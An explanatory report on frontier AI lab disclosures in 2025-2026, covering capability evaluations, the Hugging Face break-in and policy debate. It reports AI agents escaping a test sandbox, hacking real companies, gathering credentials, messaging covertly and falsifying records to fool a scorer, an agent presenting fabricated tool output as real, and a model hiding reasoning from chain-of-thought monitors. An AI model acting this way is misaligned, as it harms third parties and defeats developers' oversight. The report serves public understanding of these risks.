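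The other results were mixed. Anthropic gave Opus 4 two long virology tasks to carry out by itself, treating a score below 50 per cent as ruling the ability out and a score above 80 per cent as ruling it in. The model scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors.

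In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, only that it could not rule this out, and that it might later remove them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same account in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic confidently ruled out the need for the next level up, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

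The new deployment safeguards use separate AI models, called classifiers, to scan users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time. They block only a small class of material, which at first covered just biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as the weights unnoticed.

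Of the seven companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), only Anthropic had reported a trial measuring how much a model helps human participants. Ho and Berg, at the research group Epoch AI, asked whether the labs' biology tests measure the real risk. Anthropic itself was unsure how uplift on paper translates to the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and persistence.

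### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the rating was a precaution.

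OpenAI reasoned that small gains had added up, since its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High and each new one was slightly better. A lab that waits for one decisive jump may never see it, because a model can cross the threshold through a series of small steps that each look unimportant.

ChatGPT agent's gains over earlier OpenAI models were small. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than any of them but scored below the 42 per cent median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, it and every other model OpenAI tested beat the 63 per cent that marked the 80th percentile of PhD experts, but none reached the 80 per cent that the experts achieved by consensus. On a set of virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors.

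OpenAI also brought in outside testers. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. In another test, the agent failed to install a biology tool, wrote its own substitute, and presented the output as the real tool's results.

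Seven other experts each spent three to five hours using a version without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They expected its mistakes to set less experienced people back months and thousands of dollars, though a novice with money and patience might persist.

Fortune (2025) left out some of this caution, reporting that the rating meant the model can provide meaningful assistance to novices. That is the definition of High, but OpenAI had said it could not show that the model met it. The biosecurity nonprofit NTI praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in the same way, according to that model's system card.

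### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic made a much stronger claim, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples, all since repaired. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

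An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to attack a system. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos to find a way into a program overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning.

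In the Mythos system card, Anthropic explains that the Firefox figure comes from a test that used the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without the browser's outer layers of protection, and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos still did far better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

Outsiders could not then check most of the thousands of flaws, because software makers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this problem and published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, so that Anthropic could later prove it had them at the time. Security professionals they hired had by then checked 198 reports by hand, and in 89 per cent of them gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. That is good evidence that the reports were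 sound, though the sample was small and Anthropic chose and paid for it.

Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before other models caught up. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

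Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. It had rewritten the policy in February 2026, dropping the AI Safety Levels as names for thresholds and putting more weight on regular reports about overall risk. The card's assessment under the new policy covers known and novel biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It does not cover hacking, so Anthropic restricted its most alarming model on its own judgement.

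Anthropic was also unsure whether Mythos could significantly help people with basic training make known biological weapons, and applied strong safeguards. In one trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic would have considered a result below 1.8 notable. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, though under slightly different conditions, so differences of about one error probably mean little.

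Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19. But it conceded that, on a very literal reading of the policy, Mythos and many other models had already crossed it because they make experts more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording, and it did so in May, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic (2026)). The new wording may well describe the danger better, but the change also shows a weakness of voluntary frameworks, since companies can change the thresholds they use to assess their own models.

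A critic also argues, in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, that Anthropic published this discussion late. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes its view of the risks. Anthropic did so with the April announcement, when, by its own account, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

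### What outside testers confirmed

The best independent evidence on Mythos comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute reports that the model solved 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

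This confirms much of Anthropic's claim, but the simulated networks had no defenders on watch, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The journalist Quinn concluded from these results that it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat Anthropic described.

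Part of that case held for only a month. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The objection about missing defenders still stands, because the higher scores also came from undefended networks.

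Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic summarised in the system card, found that Mythos was good at escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with known weaknesses, but that it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly set up.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI reported its strongest finding on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in many well-defended systems. OpenAI presented this as a finding, without the "precautionary" language it had used for ChatGPT agent. The finding also goes further than the British institute was willing to go about Mythos in April, because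 it covers well-defended systems.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, two tests of exploit writing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI had delayed the release by some weeks after other models it was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Astra's release was less restricted than Mythos's. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in a security programme called Daybreak Access got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. For most users, OpenAI blocked advanced uses such as writing exploits. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, got full access to the model's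 hacking abilities.

OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating and still released it widely, which its framework allows if the safeguards are good enough. The case for safety now rests on blocks, monitoring and the model's own refusals rather than on limits to what the model can do. Anthropic moved in the same direction later in 2026. It developed its Fable models to release Mythos-level abilities more broadly, as it explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

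### Misuse and the case for doom

A finding about a model's abilities in biology or hacking is evidence about misuse, and does not by itself show that AI doom is likely. It supports the first step of the doom argument, that AI may come to exceed people in abilities that bring power, since hacking is plainly one. It is not evidence about whether a model has goals of its own or would resist correction. The reported abilities also fall well short of what it would take to cause extinction through misuse. The biological threshold closest to that danger is the one for novel weapons, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not reached it.

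Anthropic uses the word "catastrophic" in two senses. In its policy, the word generally refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a definition that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pose a serious catastrophic risk under the legal definition while posing almost no risk of the most severe harms.

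AI's ability to do AI research bears more directly on loss of control, because it is the basis of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is a model that compresses two years of progress into one. The company's index of model ability had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when analysts judged the acceleration to have begun. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human researchers. Staff thought Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, partly because experiments also need computing power. Several early reports that Mythos had made a major discovery turned out to be overstated. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders have little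 way to check this because the details of the research are secret.

The second finding concerns developers' ability to monitor models, which they do partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to, but this did not show that it would do so without instruction. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. The finding is still relevant to the argument for doom, which includes the possibility that a system hides what it is doing, something hacking scores don't measure.

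In April, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from Mythos remained low overall. In the same document, the company called it "alarming" that the world seemed on course to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

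## What did the labs disclose and warn of in the summer and autumn of 2026?

Until the summer of 2026, the labs had mostly reported what their models could do in tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems without anyone telling them to, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported break-ins by their own models. In September several people at the labs warned in public that AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. By early December the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed ways to slow AI's advance.

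### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it never intended to release. To measure the most the models could do, it had left off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

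OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They had also got into four accounts on other online services. At OpenAI, they knocked out a service for installing software on 4 July and later gained administrator control of a group of research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

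Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that roughly 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

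Many of the agents were given tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI had said in July that the break-in was an attempt to get the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected it to also check whether they had found the answers by the intended route. According to OpenAI, the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

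In July the agents acted against their developer's wishes, which is closer to the scenario in the argument for doom than a high score on a hacking test is. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI found that some agents left their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, much as instrumental convergence would predict. But the group's aim was still to pass a test. Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, not people.

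OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand what was happening. The company often uses automated monitors to check its models' written reasoning for trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

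Most of what is known about OpenAI's handling of the incident comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they looked mainly at one week in July and did not examine the company's response. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they wrote that it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what OpenAI had not disclosed.

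In September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had kept quiet about it (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). At the end of the month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

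OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. This response went further than the company's earlier reports on dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI now said that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

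### Break-ins at Anthropic and Meta

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations over the course of six runs. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

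In each test, the model had to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

The most serious harm came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in which the fictional target shared a name with a real company. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

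Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, where the model collected credentials and used them to get further in. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

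An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged by the newest of the three models, the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real, although even that model went further than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic acknowledged that this is weak evidence of improvement, because it rests on a single run and the three models faced different situations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so the incidents might never have come to light without its review.

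Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that hard training can teach a model to distort well-meaning reasoning until it permits whatever the task requires. He wrote that recent incidents involving "a non-OpenAI model" were probably an example. He did not name the model, and he works for a competitor of Mythos 5's developer, but Mythos 5's argument about the date fits his description well.

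On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its AI model had breached another company during testing. CBS News, in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, counted this as the third such case in recent weeks. In a statement carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta acknowledged that the model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service and compared the case to those at other companies. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reported that Meta blamed a mistake by the partner running the evaluation.

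The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in tests where the models were told to hack something and ran without the usual safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often the versions customers use would do the same. OpenAI later repeated its test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But the labs run such tests before they know what the models can do, and in these cases the tests themselves caused the harm.

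### What people at the labs predicted

Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) on OpenAI's website on 6 September, giving most of its judgements as his own. Based on results inside OpenAI, he strongly expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought that if development stayed on its present path, the next few years would probably bring jumps in AI ability at least as large as those since 2023.

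Pachocki worried most that nobody could be sure how a very capable system would behave in situations unlike its training. Developers have two main ways of giving a model good values. They can reward good behaviour during training, but that behaviour may not carry over to other situations. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules that should have mattered just as much. Developers can also steer a model towards the better examples in the text it was trained on, but later training on very hard tasks may undo this.

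Pachocki was also losing confidence in monitoring. OpenAI avoids directly training a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't reward the model for hiding anything in it. This is getting harder because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to train. Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning, as OpenAI had found with Astra, and can do more without writing any. Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also thought the need for defences against other AI was a strong argument for continuing to train smarter models. He gave no probability of extinction.

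Outsiders cannot check the internal results behind this forecast, but OpenAI published some figures the same day in an unsigned company post. Kahn reported that its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI was counting effort, which can go into experiments that fail, though Kahn described the figure as three days of research output. The company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

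Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 7 or 8 September. In a post on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had 159 million views, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Coxon was not speaking for any company, and the post was more an accusation about the labs' conduct than a forecast.

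Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent within a decade. By writing "we", he claimed to describe his colleagues' beliefs too, but the estimate was his alone and Anthropic did not adopt it. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

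The estimate was at most partly a reaction to the summer's events. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, cites the Washington Post's observation that Hubinger had been posting similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would simply do so.

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had convinced him over the previous few months that AI must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had attributed faster progress in its models' abilities to human researchers.

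Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People can check this prediction about loss of control once the 12 months have passed. The harm it describes falls far short of extinction, although he expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

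Anthropic itself also warned investors, in a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, who cited a Reuters story. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning gives little idea of how likely Anthropic thinks such an outcome is.

### What they asked for

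The first joint call for policy came on 28 July, before any of these essays, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, signing as individuals, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but it did not ask for a slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

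In September Pachocki went further, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared a set of safety standards. He wanted those standards to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary. But he also said OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

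Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its promises and report incidents. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote in the first person, but he committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not other labs did the same.

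Amodei did not want training to stop. He thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in 2023 made little sense at the time, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

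Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning.

Anthropic soon acted on its commitment, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI could take over its own development, so that it stopped short of full recursive self-improvement,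 and would pace progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei still considered a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

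On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

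A limit of this kind needs a measure of ability. Altman and Brockman took theirs, perplexity, from Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. The measure is attractive because it is a single number and takes little computation.

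Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became far more capable. It is also the kind of training that OpenAI paused after July. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the model mainly responsible for the attack and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during the run, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating.

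By then, OpenAI and Anthropic both said publicly that labs should accept limits on how quickly AI advances, but they had not agreed on how to measure those limits.

### The political response

Some politicians wanted much stricter limits on AI than the labs did. Early in September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As Newton describes it, the bill would prohibit companies from developing superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and tell the US government to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Sanders justified the bill by citing the companies' own leaders, who he said admitted that they did not fully understand the technology and were losing control of it. Newton doubted that the bill would reach the president's desk. In November,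 Amodei rejected a pause.

On 10 September, Axios reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless" and wanted details of that incident and of others in which models had gone rogue.

On 14 September, President Donald Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). On 29 September, he brought technology executives to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement on AI safety called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

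Basu reported that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump's adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

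In September, the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. But at the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). That position leaves room for a voluntary agreement like September's, but hardly for the legal speed limits that Amodei proposed the same month.

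## Are the labs' warnings a form of marketing?

OpenAI and Anthropic issued their starkest warnings in September 2026, when both were considering selling shares to the public. Critics quickly connected the two, but their accusations differed. Some think the warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Others think they invite rules that would shut out rivals, distract people from harms that AI is already doing, or shift blame from companies to machines. Each accusation could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

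### Do warnings sell AI?

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies with enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He thinks the risks may be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he argues that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

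Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose warnings spread widely in September, believe what they say.

If warnings work as advertising, investors should welcome them, or at least not mind. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts about this in the week Coxon resigned. Naveen Sarma of S&P said the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. But Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some of his peers feared that doom talk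 would lead the White House to take a stake in the company. These comments are decent support for the charge that the warnings are marketing, but they are a few people's opinions and don't measure how anyone invested.

If the warnings are marketing, companies should also stress the danger most when they are selling. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, seems at first to fit that prediction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe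 caused by AI.

However, most of those pages concern other things, such as a dispute with the Pentagon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction seriously, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned it only briefly, played the danger down and tried to sound like a normal company. Amodei promised an "age of miracles" when he pitched the shares to investors in November, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*. If the company believed that talk of extinction sold shares, it was odd to emphasise other things when selling them.

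In its initial public offering, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that the top of that range valued the company at $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion some had suggested a few weeks earlier. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, which Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, put at 17 per cent above the offer price. That implies an offer price of about $83, above the original range.

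So two months of public warnings did not deter buyers. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings, and Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to attract investors on its own.

The summer's break-ins are worse advertising than general talk of superintelligence. In a TechCrunch discussion summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI公司频频警告人类末日* (2026), Kirsten Korosec suggested that frequent stories about models escaping their limits work as a boast about ability, even if nobody plans it that way. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents did not look like polished publicity and made the companies seem not to have full control of their own models. That impression may put customers off; one investment chief told Peck that he worried far less about the end of humanity than about a security failure that costs a company money.

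### Do warnings bring rules that shut out rivals?

A large company can afford auditors, evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, made the charge to the New York Post: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

Amodei's proposals make this charge stronger than it was in 2023, because he wants the leading labs to agree on limits to the rate of progress. Such an agreement may conflict with competition law, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the labs were lobbying on antitrust by October. Limits could also preserve the labs' current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence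 is already leading to decisions that make AI more concentrated and less transparent.

If the labs were using fear to obtain such rules, they should be spending money to get them. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, but OpenAI's allies have spent money on the other side. In one New York race, Earle reports, groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, while Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked him. Bores lost. The heads of the two companies sounded much alike in September, even though their allies had been funding opposite sides.

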